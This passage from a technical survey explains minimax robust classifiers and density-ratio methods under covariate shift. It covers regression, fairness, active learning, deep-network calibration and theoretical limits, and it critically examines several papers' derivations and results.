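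They also prove that the adversary's probabilities are proportional to Q(y|x)^((β−1)/β), where Q is the predictor's distribution. With β = 2 and two labels, if the predictor gives a label 80% probability, the adversary gives it 67%. At β = 1 the exponent is zero, so the adversary makes all labels that the predictor might draw equally likely. In the limit of log-loss the exponent is 1, and the two players assign the same probabilities.

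Bondugula and colleagues assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. The derivation also holds under covariate shift if every score is multiplied by r(x), though they have not tested that version. The β = 2 row for the poll relies on this extension.

*Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* also assumes identically distributed data, and aims to reduce the computation needed for training under 0-1 loss. Its adversary chooses the inputs as well as the labels, so the objective depends on the worst input instead of an average, and standard stochastic gradient methods do not apply. The equivalent linear program has one constraint for each pair of a training example and a non-empty set of labels, which gives about 10 million constraints for 10,000 examples and ten labels.

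The algorithm starts with a few constraints and a few statistics, solves the small problem, adds the most violated constraints and the most useful statistics, and repeats. To find the worst set of labels for an example, it sorts the labels by score and adds them one at a time until the threshold stops rising, so it doesn't have to check all 1,023 sets. This made training up to 10 times faster in general and around 100 times faster with many labels. Under covariate shift, the target inputs are given and the objective is an average over them, so Segovia-Martín and colleagues can use ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

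### Predicting numbers

*Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) extends the game to real-valued labels, such as prices or forces. This creates a new difficulty because no uniform distribution exists over all real numbers. At an input that the source lacks, the adversary could spread the label ever more widely and raise the log-loss without limit.

The analyst therefore supplies a base distribution, P_0(y|x), as the prediction to fall back on. The payoff becomes the predictor's log-loss minus that of the base distribution. As Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) write in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, the solution is

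P(y|x) ∝ P_0(y|x) · exp(r(x) · θ·f(x,y))

Classification follows the same pattern, with the uniform distribution as the base, and has the same form of guarantee. The predictor can always choose the base distribution and get a relative loss of zero, so if the true distribution lies in the adversary's set, the robust predictor's expected log-loss is never higher than the base's.

If the base is a bell curve with mean m_0 and variance v_0, and the statistics are y² and y multiplied by each input, the prediction is also a bell curve. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, give its mean and variance explicitly. In slightly rearranged form, they are

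variance(x) = 1 / (r(x) · a + 1/v_0)

mean(x) = variance(x) · (r(x) · a · g(x) + m_0/v_0)

Here a comes from the coefficient on y² and measures how precise the source data are, and g(x) is a linear function of the inputs. The mean is thus a weighted average of the fitted line and the base mean, and the density ratio sets the weight on the line. Suppose the base has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the line predicts 20 and a = 1:

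| Density ratio | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 19.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 18.18 | 3.02 |
| 0.01 | 10.00 | 7.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 10.00 |

As long as a is positive, the predicted spread grows with distance from the source data, up to the spread of the base distribution. If the base is too narrow, the method is overconfident where it should be cautious, and this cannot be detected from the source data. In classification, the uniform distribution is an obvious neutral base, but regression has no equivalent.

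Liu, Shi and colleagues used the method to teach a simulated drone to land quickly without crashing. The algorithm had to learn how the air affects the drone near the ground. It started with a set of landing paths and ruled out any whose worst case under the predicted uncertainty was unsafe. It then flew the fastest remaining path and retrained on the new data. It achieved shorter landing times than versions that used Gaussian processes, a common way to model uncertainty.

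Their theoretical bound on the squared error is less convincing. It assumes that importance weights are bounded, which again requires the support condition, although the algorithm can help by choosing paths close to earlier data. The proof also uses |y² − ŷ²| as an upper bound on (y − ŷ)², where ŷ is the prediction. This fails when y and ŷ have opposite signs. For example, if y = 1 and ŷ = −1, the squared error is 4 but |y² − ŷ²| is 0. The algorithm uses a multiple of the predicted standard deviation instead of the theoretical bound.

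Guo and his co-authors use records of an old decision policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. An input is a situation and the action taken, and the label is the resulting reward. If the old policy chose an action 10% of the time in some situation and the new one would choose it 80% of the time, the old-to-new density ratio is 0.125 and the base distribution has more influence on the estimated reward. Their estimators beat the competing methods in over 90% of the cases where only the policy changed, and in over 72% when the mix of situations could change as well.

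### Fairness on the adversary's labels

A classifier that treats two groups fairly on the source may not do so on the target. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) add a fairness requirement to the log-loss game. They focus on equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups. In lending, for example, men and women who would repay a loan must have the same chance of being predicted to repay.

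Checking this on the target requires knowing who would repay, and the analyst has no target labels. Rezaei and colleagues use the adversary's labels in their place. The payoff becomes

expected log-loss + κ · (true positive rate in group 1 − true positive rate in group 0)

Both terms are averages over target inputs, with labels chosen by the adversary. The adversary must still reproduce the source statistics. For each group, it must also match a preset value for the share of the target that belongs to the group and has a positive label. That share is also unknown, so the plain robust classifier is used to estimate it.

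The predictor again stops copying the adversary. If Q is its probability of a positive label at some input, the adversary's probability is

A = Q / (1 − k · Q · (1 − Q))

where k is κ divided by the preset share for group 1, and minus κ divided by the preset share for group 0. With k = 0.5 and Q = 60%, the adversary plays 68%, and with k = −0.5 it plays 54%. No closed formula gives Q itself, but a binary search finds it quickly at each input. A further search adjusts κ until the difference in true positive rates is zero according to the adversary.

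This does not guarantee equal opportunity under the true labels. The adversary's distribution is the worst case for the combined payoff, and another distribution that meets the same constraints could give unequal rates. The preset shares may also be wrong. If a group is rare in the source, the plain robust classifier puts about half of its members in the positive class. If only 20% would repay, the method equalizes rates among people most of whom would not repay. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it requires equal rates of positive predictions regardless of the true labels, so the analyst can check it from target inputs alone.

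Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on data about criminal reoffending, credit, drug use and heart arrhythmia, with three strengths of shift for each. It had the smallest average gap in true positive rates over ten random samplings in 10 of the 12 settings. In four of those, its error rate also matched or beat the best alternative. On the arrhythmia data, improving fairness slightly increased the error rate. On the reoffending data, the best κ was close to zero under larger shifts, so the plain robust classifier was already nearly as fair. On the drug data, both robust methods' results depended heavily on the estimated density ratios when the shift was small.

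Du and Wu (2021), in *Fair and Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, let the adversary choose the weights of the source examples but not the labels, much as Wen and colleagues did. When target inputs are available, the weights must stay close to their estimated values. Without target inputs, the method sorts the source examples into 300 clusters, and the adversary picks one weight per cluster within a fixed distance of 1. Du and Wu call this range a Wasserstein ball, although their stated constraint only limits how far the weights depart from uniform.

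They aim for demographic parity, so they do not need an adversary to supply labels. On census income data, a fair logistic regression that ignored the shift had a gap between men and women of 2.3 percentage points on the source but 9.6 on the target. With target inputs, their method reduced the target gap to 4.2 points and raised accuracy from 76.2% to 78.2%. Without target inputs, the gap was 2.4 points and accuracy was 76.8%. Unlike the game of Rezaei and colleagues, the method needs source examples of every kind of person in the target, because it relies on reweighting.

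## Using the confidence in active learning and deep networks

In active learning, a program chooses which examples people should label next. In 2015, Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart used the robust classifier's uncertainty to make that choice. Researchers later built the density ratio into deep networks, where confident predictions can serve as extra training labels.

### A learner that creates its own shift

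Active learning is useful when labels are hard to obtain, for example when each one requires an invasive medical test. The learner starts with a pool of unlabelled inputs, requests a label for one, updates its classifier and repeats. The most common rule, uncertainty sampling, requests the label of the input whose prediction has the highest entropy.

The labelled examples soon stop being representative of the pool, but the learner chooses them by their inputs alone, so P(y|x) stays the same. This is covariate shift, with the labelled examples as the source and the whole pool as the target. Every source input also belongs to the target, as the robust guarantee requires.

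Logistic regression can easily get stuck in this setting. In a two-dimensional example from Liu and colleagues, the first label is positive and the second, a noisy label from a corner of the data, is negative. The classifier draws a boundary between the two points and becomes confident about everything far from it. Uncertainty sampling then keeps requesting labels near this false boundary and avoids the ones that would show that it is wrong. After ten labels the predictions are still badly wrong, although logistic regression fitted to the full dataset would do fairly well.

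Practitioners often respond by making the choice of examples more random, either by labeling a random batch first or by picking each example from about ten drawn at random. Liu and colleagues object that this leaves the underlying problem unsolved and gives up much of the benefit of choosing.

### Uncertainty as a guide to the next label

Suppose the pool divides evenly into regions A and B, and nine of the ten labels so far come from A. The density ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in B. The table compares two candidates for the next label, using the same scores for both classifiers to isolate the effect of the ratio.

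| Candidate | Density ratio | Score difference | Entropy, logistic regression (bits) | Entropy, robust (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A, near the boundary | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| In B, far from the boundary | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Logistic regression requests another label from A. The robust classifier requests one from B, where a single label supports all its predictions.

The robust classifier's target entropy bounds its expected log-loss, so Liu and colleagues conclude that a strategy that efficiently reduces the classifier's uncertainty also efficiently reduces its loss. Logistic regression has no such guarantee under covariate shift, because its entropy can fall while its loss stays high.

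The bound does not prove that uncertainty sampling is efficient. It concerns the average entropy of the pool, while uncertainty sampling selects the single most uncertain input, whose label may provide little information about the others. Entropy also reflects both missing evidence and label noise. If an input's label is close to a coin toss, its prediction should stay uncertain however many labels the learner collects nearby.

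The bound is also less reliable in practice than in theory. Liu and colleagues gave each statistic a slack equal to its 95% margin of error. With four inputs, they used 15 statistics. If the errors were independent, all 15 would be within their margins only 46% of the time. The margins also assume random sampling, which active learning deliberately avoids.

The ratio requires an estimate of the labelled density. Liu and colleagues placed a bell curve around each labelled input and chose the width that best fitted the inputs of the whole dataset. If the curves are too narrow, the classifier predicts almost uniformly away from the labelled points. If they are too wide, they indicate support where the learner has no labels, and the bound is unlikely to hold.

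### The first twenty labels

They tested the strategy on 150 irises, 210 seeds, 336 *E. coli* proteins and 1,372 banknotes, with two classes in each task. They split each dataset at random 30 times, held out 20% for testing each time, and plotted the loss after each of the first 20 labels.

On the iris and seed data, logistic regression did worse with uncertainty sampling than with randomly chosen labels at all 20 steps, whether or not it used importance weights. On the banknote data, it did worse for the first ten steps. This did not happen on the protein data, where the early patterns extrapolated correctly.

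On all four datasets, the robust classifier with uncertainty sampling had a log-loss below the uniform baseline of 1 bit from the start. Its loss was lower than or comparable to every other method's throughout, and it had the highest accuracy at almost every step.

Part of this advantage comes from the classifier, not the choice of labels. With randomly chosen labels, the robust classifier still did better than ordinary and reweighted logistic regression, except on the protein data, where both overtook it by the twentieth label. Liu and colleagues also tried requesting the label of the point with the lowest density ratio, ignoring the predictions. This did not clearly improve on random choice, so spreading labels over the pool does not by itself explain the gain.

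The datasets are small and have at most eight inputs. Ziebart, in the slides *Pessimism is Great for Machine Learning!*, lists effective active learning in high dimensions and a stronger theory of robust active learning as open questions. The slides are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. A system that is less confident where it lacks labelled data can ask a person instead of acting on a guess, which is relevant to safety. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, examine the conceptual and methodological links between the two fields more broadly.

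### A temperature for each input

For image classification, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift*, train a neural network for the density ratio together with the network that classifies the images. The classifier keeps the robust form:

P(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x) · θ_y·φ(x))

Here φ(x) is a list of features that the task network computes from the image, and θ_y holds the coefficients for label y. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides all of a network's scores by one number, T. The robust formula multiplies each image's scores by the ratio r(x), so each image has its own temperature, 1/r(x).

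The ratio network is a domain classifier with source and target probabilities τ_s(x) and τ_t(x), so r(x) = τ_s(x)/τ_t(x) when each training batch has equal numbers of both. The joint training loss is

E_trg[−ln P(y|x)] + E_pooled[−ln τ_d(x)]

where d is the sample that an image came from. The left-hand term is the task loss and the right-hand term is the domain loss. The gradient of the task loss for θ and φ needs only labelled source examples, as in the original method. The domain classifier learns from both terms.

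That last step departs from the original theory. The appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), writes the task loss as the target average of ln Z(x) minus θ·c, and treats θ·c as fixed. The derivative with respect to the ratio at x is then

Σ_y P(y|x) · θ_y·φ(x)

This derivative is the average score under the classifier's own probabilities, so it requires no target labels. But θ·c replaces a target average that contains the ratio, and the two are equal only when the ratio is correct. As a result, the derivative depends on the scores' zero point, which is arbitrary. At r = 1, two labels with scores 1 and 0 get the same probabilities as two labels with scores 0 and −1. The derivative is 0.73 for the first pair and −0.27 for the second, so training lowers the ratio for the first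 and raises it for the second.

Wang and colleagues also add class regularization to discourage extreme predictions. It has a strength ρ between 0 and 1 (they call it r). If u is the true label's score after multiplication by the density ratio, training replaces it with

(u + ρ) / (1 + ρ)

This moves the score towards 1. With ρ = 0.5, a score of 4 becomes 3 and a score of −2 becomes −1. At prediction time the same change applies to every label, so it divides all score differences by 1 + ρ. With ρ = 0.5, a prediction of 88% becomes 79%.

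This formula is derived from a game in which log-loss on the true label carries extra weight. The proof assumes that the predictor should still copy the adversary's probabilities, which is wrong when the weights differ. If the adversary gives two labels 50% each and their weights are 1.5 and 1, the predictor's best reply is 60% and 40%. Class regularization may still be useful in training, but the original game's guarantee does not apply to it.

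### What learned ratios do to the guarantee

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weights trained this way lose their original properties as density ratios. In the earlier version, they advise against using these weights where true ratios are essential. The guarantee on log-loss needs true ratios because it relies on P_trg(x) · r(x) equaling P_src(x). With other ratios, training still matches the statistics on the source, but the errors may no longer cancel on the target.

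In the two-cell example, the correct ratios are 4 in cell A and 0.25 in cell B, and the robust classifier has an expected loss of 0.880 bits whatever the true label probabilities are. Suppose the domain classifier learns ratios of 2 and 0.5 instead. Matching the source share of positive labels, 0.84, then gives predictions of 0.893 and 0.629, with a target entropy of 0.859 bits. If the true probabilities of a positive label are 1 in cell A and 0.2 in cell B, the expected loss is 1.056 bits, which exceeds both the entropy and the uniform baseline.

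The usual margins of error apply to statistics that the analyst chose before seeing the labels. A deep network fits its features to those same labels, so the measured averages of these features can be off by much more than the usual margins.

The method therefore needs experimental evidence of its value. Wang and colleagues report that their learned ratios mostly stay between 0.1 and 10. This makes training stable but limits how far confidence can drop on images that the source data does not cover at all.

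### Calibration on images

A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of its predictions made with 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence, 15 in this case, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Wang and colleagues measured it on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet photo collection. They grouped the images by the share of human annotators who recognized each one as its labelled category:

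| Annotators who agreed with the label | No correction | Temperature scaling | Robust, learned ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.2694 | 0.2624 | 0.0129 |
| 20–40% | 0.1818 | 0.1745 | 0.0036 |
| 40–60% | 0.1344 | 0.1281 | 0.0012 |
| 60–80% | 0.0667 | 0.0601 | 0.0019 |
| 80–100% | 0.0319 | 0.0246 | 0.0019 |

The improvement is very large, but the density ratio can hardly explain it. According to the earlier version's appendix, the average ratio for the network used in this test ranged only from 0.686 to 0.693 across the five groups, which is close to using a single temperature of 1.45 for every image. The temperature-scaling baseline used 1.5 and barely improved on no correction. Unless the ratio varied widely within the groups, the gain must have come from something else in the training.

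The errors are also suspiciously small. A perfectly calibrated classifier that is right on 70% of 5,000 test images would have a measured error of about 0.005 by chance alone, even if all its predictions fell in one bin, and more if they spread over 15. Errors of 0.001 to 0.002 would be normal only if accuracy were close to 0 or 100%, and the paper does not report the accuracy for these groups.

Wang and colleagues also report that images people find harder get lower ratios. This was clear for AlexNet, an older network, whose average ratio rose from 2.58 in the hardest group to 4.09 in the easiest. For the newer ResNet50 and DenseNet121, the groups differed by around 1% or less.

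Wang and colleagues also ran a test on VisDA, where the source contains computer-generated images of 12 kinds of object and the target contains real photographs. Their method reduced the calibration error from 9.58% without correction to 2.15%. Temperature scaling reached 2.14%, but it used target labels. Their appendix lists 55.04% accuracy for the uncorrected network and 77.07% for the temperature-scaled one. Temperature scaling cannot change which label ranks first, so the two accuracies cannot come from the same network on the same images.

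### Confident predictions as training labels

Self-training treats a classifier's most confident predictions on target data as true labels. After each pass through the data, Wang and colleagues add these predictions to the labelled set, use the enlarged set as the new source and train again. Overconfidence is harmful in self-training because a wrong label added at one step can cause errors in all the later ones.

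On VisDA, the fairest comparison is between methods that start from the same pretrained network. That network had 61.17% average accuracy over the 12 categories. CRST, an earlier self-training method that also discourages overconfidence, raised it to 84.21%, and the robust version raised it to 85.25%. The robust version was better than CRST in eight categories but worse in the other four, including cars, where it was seven points worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two other methods, which do not estimate uncertainty, had already achieved higher accuracy on VisDA.

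They then removed one component at a time. Setting ρ to zero leaves the original robust formula with a learned ratio, and setting every ratio to 1 leaves only class regularization. Neither component alone improved or reduced performance, and the best results required both. This gives little support for using the minimax formula alone to select training labels.

VisDA also violates the covariate-shift assumption. The ratio of source to target images ranged from 1.42 to 4.23 across categories, so the label frequencies changed between domains. Wang and colleagues take their results as a sign that the method is useful even when its assumptions don't hold. This is reasonable for accuracy, but the theoretical guarantee still depends on those assumptions.

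Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with many unlabelled examples. FixMatch, a widely used method, labels a lightly altered image when its confidence exceeds a threshold, then trains the network to give a heavily altered copy the same label. Wang and colleagues replaced its confidence with that of the robust classifier, using labelled source images and unlabelled target images:

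| Source and target | Source labels | FixMatch, target accuracy | Robust version, target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 to STL10 | 4,000 | 59.61% | 69.38% |
| CIFAR10 to STL10 | 250 | 47.92% | 66.01% |
| CIFAR10 to STL10 | 40 | 23.50% | 63.69% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 40,000 | 26.50% | 30.96% |

The gains on STL10, a collection of small photographs, are the largest in the paper, but the robust version started from a network already trained with FixMatch. Starting from one trained on unlabelled images from CIFAR10, another collection of small photographs, added about five points on STL10, and the FixMatch baseline did not use those images. If the table uses that starting point, it accounts for about half of the gain with 4,000 labels. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, both methods still misclassified more than two thirds of the digits.

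### Calibration without matching the inputs

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, ask when calibration on the source carries over to the target. Let S be the classifier's list of label probabilities for an input. They prove that the link between stated confidence and actual frequency is the same in both populations if and only if, for every label y and every value s of S,

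E_src[P(y|x) | S = s] = E_trg[P(y|x) | S = s]

Suppose a classifier predicts an 80% probability of disease for both young and old patients, but the true rate is 90% for the young and 70% for the old. It is calibrated on a source with equal numbers of each, but its prediction is ten points too high on a target of old patients only. If both groups had a true rate of 80%, changing the age mix would not affect calibration. The classifier therefore needs to group patients with similar true rates, and the analyst does not need to make the source and target populations look alike.

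Dong and colleagues turn this condition into a training penalty. They sort source and target inputs into bins by confidence and compare the average of P(y|x) in each bin. The penalty is

Σ_j w_j · ‖average over the source in bin j − average over the target in bin j‖

where w_j is the share of target inputs in bin j. Computing this from small training batches would bias the gradient, so they keep running estimates of the averages. The number of examples needed for an accuracy of ε grows like B/ε² for B bins.

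The weak point is P(y|x), which is unknown. Dong and colleagues estimate it with an extra output layer trained on source labels. Far from the source data, that layer has to extrapolate, which is the problem Liu and Ziebart set out to avoid. If it extrapolates badly, the averages can match even though the true rates differ.

They compared their method with several others on three collections of digits, using one as the target and the other two as the source. TransCal relies on importance weights. PseudoCal blends pairs of images to imitate the target. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points, averaged over ten runs, for two networks:

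| Target and network | No correction | TransCal | PseudoCal | Robust, learned ratio | Expectation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 8.5 |
| MNIST, DenseNet40 | 23.4 | 19.8 | 9.7 | 14.8 | 9.2 |
| USPS, LeNet-5 | 22.9 | 21.8 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 8.1 |
| USPS, DenseNet40 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
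| SVHN, DenseNet40 | 80.8 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 42.0 | 38.4 |

The robust method had a lower error than TransCal in every row. PseudoCal did better than the robust method on MNIST and on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. On SVHN, where the shift is largest, the robust method's error was much lower than PseudoCal's and only two to four points higher than that of expectation consistency. One would expect this pattern from a method that lowers its confidence when the source resembles the target less.

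Dong and colleagues group the robust method with importance weighting and list it as unable to handle unbounded density ratios. But the original formula predicts almost uniformly where importance weights are very large, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The learned ratios are a more likely source of trouble. On SVHN, the uncorrected DenseNet40 was overconfident by 80.8 points, so it was right at most 19.2% of the time. If it had kept its labels but given each a confidence of 10%, as in a uniform guess among ten digits, its confidence would have been within ten points of its accuracy. With exact density ratios, the robust method would have predicted almost uniformly, because handwritten digits and photographed house numbers hardly overlap.

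## When the guarantee fails or says little

Learned density ratios can keep the robust classifier from making near-uniform predictions on images, but its guarantee no longer holds. This conflict also arises well beyond images. In the abstract of their 2014 paper, Liu and Ziebart write that their approach "requires only accurate estimates of statistics under the source distribution", but the log-loss guarantee also requires accurate density ratios, a target that contains the source's inputs, and target labels that agree with the source averages. Even when all these conditions hold, the guaranteed log-loss may be no better than the uniform baseline.

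### Wrong density ratios

Suppose the analyst uses an estimate r̂(x) in place of r(x). If Ẑ(x) makes the resulting probabilities sum to 1, the expected target log-loss in natural units is

loss = E_trg[ln Ẑ(x)] − θ·E_trg[r̂(x) · f(x,y)]

With the correct ratio, the second average would equal the source average c for every member of the adversary's set. Separating out that part gives

loss = E_trg[ln Ẑ(x)] − θ·c − θ·E_trg[(r̂(x) − r(x)) · f(x,y)]

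The last term depends on the true labels, so the loss is no longer the same for every member of Ξ. The term also grows with θ and, if all statistics lie between −1 and 1, its size is at most the sum of the coefficients' absolute values times E_trg|r̂ − r|. A penalty on large coefficients therefore limits the damage from wrong ratios as well as from sampling error.

In the two-cell example, using ratios of 2 and 0.5 instead of 4 and 0.25 raised the loss above the baseline under one pair of true rates. The table adds the other two pairs, with losses in bits:

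| True positive rates in A and B | Correct ratios | Ratios of 2 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.880 | 0.873 |
| 1 and 0.2 | 0.880 | 1.056 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0.880 | 0.689 |

The true density ratio always averages 1 over the target, but the wrong ratios average 0.8. Multiplying both by 1.25 would correct the average without changing the predictions, because θ would shrink by the same factor.

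The best reply to this objection is that the robust classifier tolerates errors in the density ratio r(x) where reweighting is most sensitive to them. Suppose the true ratio at an input is 0.01 and the analyst estimates 0.02. The importance weight falls from 100 to 50, which could change a reweighted classifier a great deal, but the robust classifier's probability for a score difference of 2 only moves from 50.5% to 51.0%. The robust classifier is sensitive to the absolute error in r, averaged over the target. The serious mistakes are a moderate estimate where the true ratio is near zero, and errors at the largest ratios. Errors at the largest ratios are a particular risk for analysts who estimate the two densities separately. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) points out that division amplifies errors where the denominator is near zero, and the denominator of r(x) is the target density.

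An analyst can bound the average error through the domain classifier that produced the ratios. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, prove such a bound for importance weights. With the roles of source and target swapped, and equal numbers of examples from each, it becomes

E_trg|r̂ − r| ≤ √(2Δ) / γ

Here Δ is the amount, in nats, by which the domain classifier's log-loss exceeds the best possible log-loss. The classifier's probabilities must lie between γ and 1 − γ. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.05, it allows an average error of 0.25 even when Δ is only 0.00008. The analyst also rarely knows the best possible loss, which is needed to compute Δ.

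### Ratios that fit every average and are still wrong

Enabe and Provasi train a network to estimate importance weights under hard constraints. The weights must average 1 over the source, and the weighted source averages of chosen functions must match the target's. A similar network for r(x) would suit the robust classifier, because the error term vanishes if the expected score, as a function of the input, is a combination of the matched functions. But the expected score depends on the unknown P(y|x), so the analyst can't be sure that the chosen functions are the right ones.

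One test of the network used two bell curves of equal width, half a standard deviation apart, with 10,000 examples from each. Without constraints, the network already reproduced the averages of the input and its square to within sampling error, but its root-mean-square error was 0.127, so matching averages is a weak test of a density ratio. Requiring the weights to average 1 lowered the error to 0.094, and matching the other two averages lowered it to 0.080, still above the target of 0.05 set in advance.

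When the curves were 1.5 or 2 standard deviations apart, the network underestimated the largest weights, and the second moment of its weights was 26% to 87% too low. Inverting such weights to get r(x) will overestimate the ratio where source examples are scarce and make the robust classifier too confident there. Fitting r(x) directly is safer, because underestimating its largest values would then mostly reduce confidence where source examples are plentiful.

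Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, prove that neural networks estimate an importance weight with no upper limit at nearly the best possible rate, if the weight's distribution on source data has tails no heavier than an exponential distribution's. A source and target that are normal distributions with equal variance but different means violate this condition, and by symmetry they also violate it for r(x).

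Ren-Rui Liu and colleagues first estimate a relative ratio, as in relative reweighting, then truncate it and convert it back to an ordinary importance weight. With an equal mixture, a relative ratio q corresponds to a weight of q/(2 − q). Raising q from 1.90 to 1.95 roughly doubles the weight, from 19 to 39, but lowers the density ratio r, which the robust classifier uses, only from 0.053 to 0.026. The sensitivity of this conversion is a problem for reweighting but does not harm the robust classifier here.

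### One hundred small shifts

With many input variables, the guarantee can be useless even if the ratios are exact. Suppose source and target are both Gaussian, with independent variables of unit variance, and their means differ by 0.5 in each of d variables. The logarithm of r(x) then averages −d/8 over target inputs and +d/8 over source inputs, with a standard deviation of √d/2 in both cases. The table uses the median as the typical ratio.

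| Variables that shift | Typical r(x) at target inputs | Accuracy of the best domain classifier | Second moment of the importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 60% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 69% | 2.7 |
| 25 | 0.044 | 89% | 518 |
| 100 | 0.0000037 | 99.4% | 72 billion |

The shift in any single variable looks small, since even the best rule for guessing an input's origin from one variable is right only 60% of the time. With 100 variables, the log ratio averages −12.5 on target inputs and +12.5 on source inputs, so a typical ratio is about 4 in a million on target inputs and about 270,000 on source inputs.

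If the classifier predicts a probability of 0.9 at a typical source input, the same score difference at a typical target input gives 0.5 to ten decimal places. Half of source inputs have a source-to-target density ratio above 270,000, but only about one target input in 3.5 million does. The adversary can therefore meet the source averages almost entirely with inputs that are very rare in the target.

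Reweighting does no better, because by the usual rule of thumb it would need 72 billion source examples to match one target example. Ordinary logistic regression could still do well, but that depends on the log-odds being linear in the inputs.

### What learned representations assume

Better estimation of the ratio does not solve this problem. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) handles high dimension by building the ratio from projections, which are weighted sums of the inputs. In the Gaussian example, a single projection determines the ratio, so a method of this kind could estimate it well, but it would then correctly give 4 in a million.

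A smaller representation of the input can make the ratio less extreme. If the label depends on only four of the 100 variables, a classifier that uses those four has a typical ratio of 0.61. The ratio also becomes easier to estimate. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, with the smoothness parameter equal to 1, halving the squared error of the estimated ratio takes about two million billion times the data with 100 inputs, but 11 times with five. These are worst-case figures for ratios of any smooth shape, and the Gaussian ratio is much easier to estimate. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) cites recent results in which neural networks benefit automatically when high-dimensional inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface.

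The guarantee carries over only if the representation keeps everything that affects the label. Suppose that, at a given blood pressure, 10% of young patients and 40% of old patients have a condition, and that 80% of the source patients but only 20% of the target patients are young. If the representation drops age, the rate of the condition at that blood pressure is 16% in the source and 34% in the target. Covariate shift therefore fails for the representation, even though it holds for the original data.

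Source labels can reveal this mistake only if the source contains enough old patients. Training a network on young patients alone would do nothing to make it retain information about age. Learned ratios therefore can't be judged by how reasonable they look.

### Source inputs that the target lacks

If the target contains inputs that the source lacks, the robust classifier predicts uniformly on them and the guarantee still holds. Source inputs that never occur in the target are more harmful, because the adversary can use them to satisfy the constraints on source averages without changing the target loss.

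Suppose half of a hospital's labelled patients are children and half are adults, and the classifier will only see adults. The only statistic constraining the adversary is the share of labelled patients who are healthy, 70%. The adversary can make 90% of the children and 50% of the adults healthy, which averages 70%. The predictor's best choice is then to give each adult a 50% probability of being healthy, which guarantees a log-loss of at most 1 bit. The worst case is the same even if 90% of the adults and 50% of the children are in fact healthy.

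More generally, if a share u of the source lies outside the target, the adversary can keep every target prediction at 50% as long as the measured share of positive labels is within u/2 of one half. Extra statistics that separate adults from children would prevent this.

A simpler remedy is to discard the children before measuring anything. This is valid under covariate shift because the analyst selects examples only by their inputs, which leaves P(y|x) unchanged. The measured share for adults is then 90%, and the guarantee improves to 0.47 bits. Double weighting does the same automatically. But in the 100-variable Gaussian case, almost all the source examples lie where the target has hardly any inputs, so discarding them would leave little data.

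### How much overlap learning requires

Without stronger assumptions about how labels depend on inputs, no method can learn about regions that the source does not cover. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, measures the coverage with

E_trg[p_src(x)^(−γ)]

where p_src is the source density. The average is large when much of the target lies where the source is thin. Let γ* be the largest exponent up to which it stays finite. With n labelled source examples and no target labels, the squared error shrinks like n^(−γ*) or like n^(−2β/(2β+d)), whichever is slower, ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of inputs and β, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the unknown function is. The second rate is the usual one without a shift when the source covers its inputs well. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on these exponents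 for every pair of distributions in the class.

For example, suppose there is one input, β = 1, and the source and target distributions are exponential, so their densities fall by a constant factor with each unit of distance. Then γ* is the target's decay rate divided by the source's.

| Target's decay relative to the source's | Exponent of the error | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
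| Equal | 2/3 | 2.8 times |
| Half as fast | 1/2 | 4 times |
| A tenth as fast | 1/10 | 1,024 times |

If part of the target distribution lies where the source density is zero, γ* is zero and the theory gives no rate from source labels. The robust classifier's guarantee still holds in that region, but only because it is no stronger there than the guarantee for a uniform prediction. The theory is about regression, but estimating P(y|x) is closely related, since the label probability is the average of a label coded as 0 or 1.

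Adding a relatively small number of target labels can substantially reduce the error. When the target distribution decays half as fast as the source distribution, a million source labels alone give an error of about 0.001, and ten thousand target labels alone give about 0.002, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Together they give about 0.0005, because each sample covers inputs that are rare in the other.

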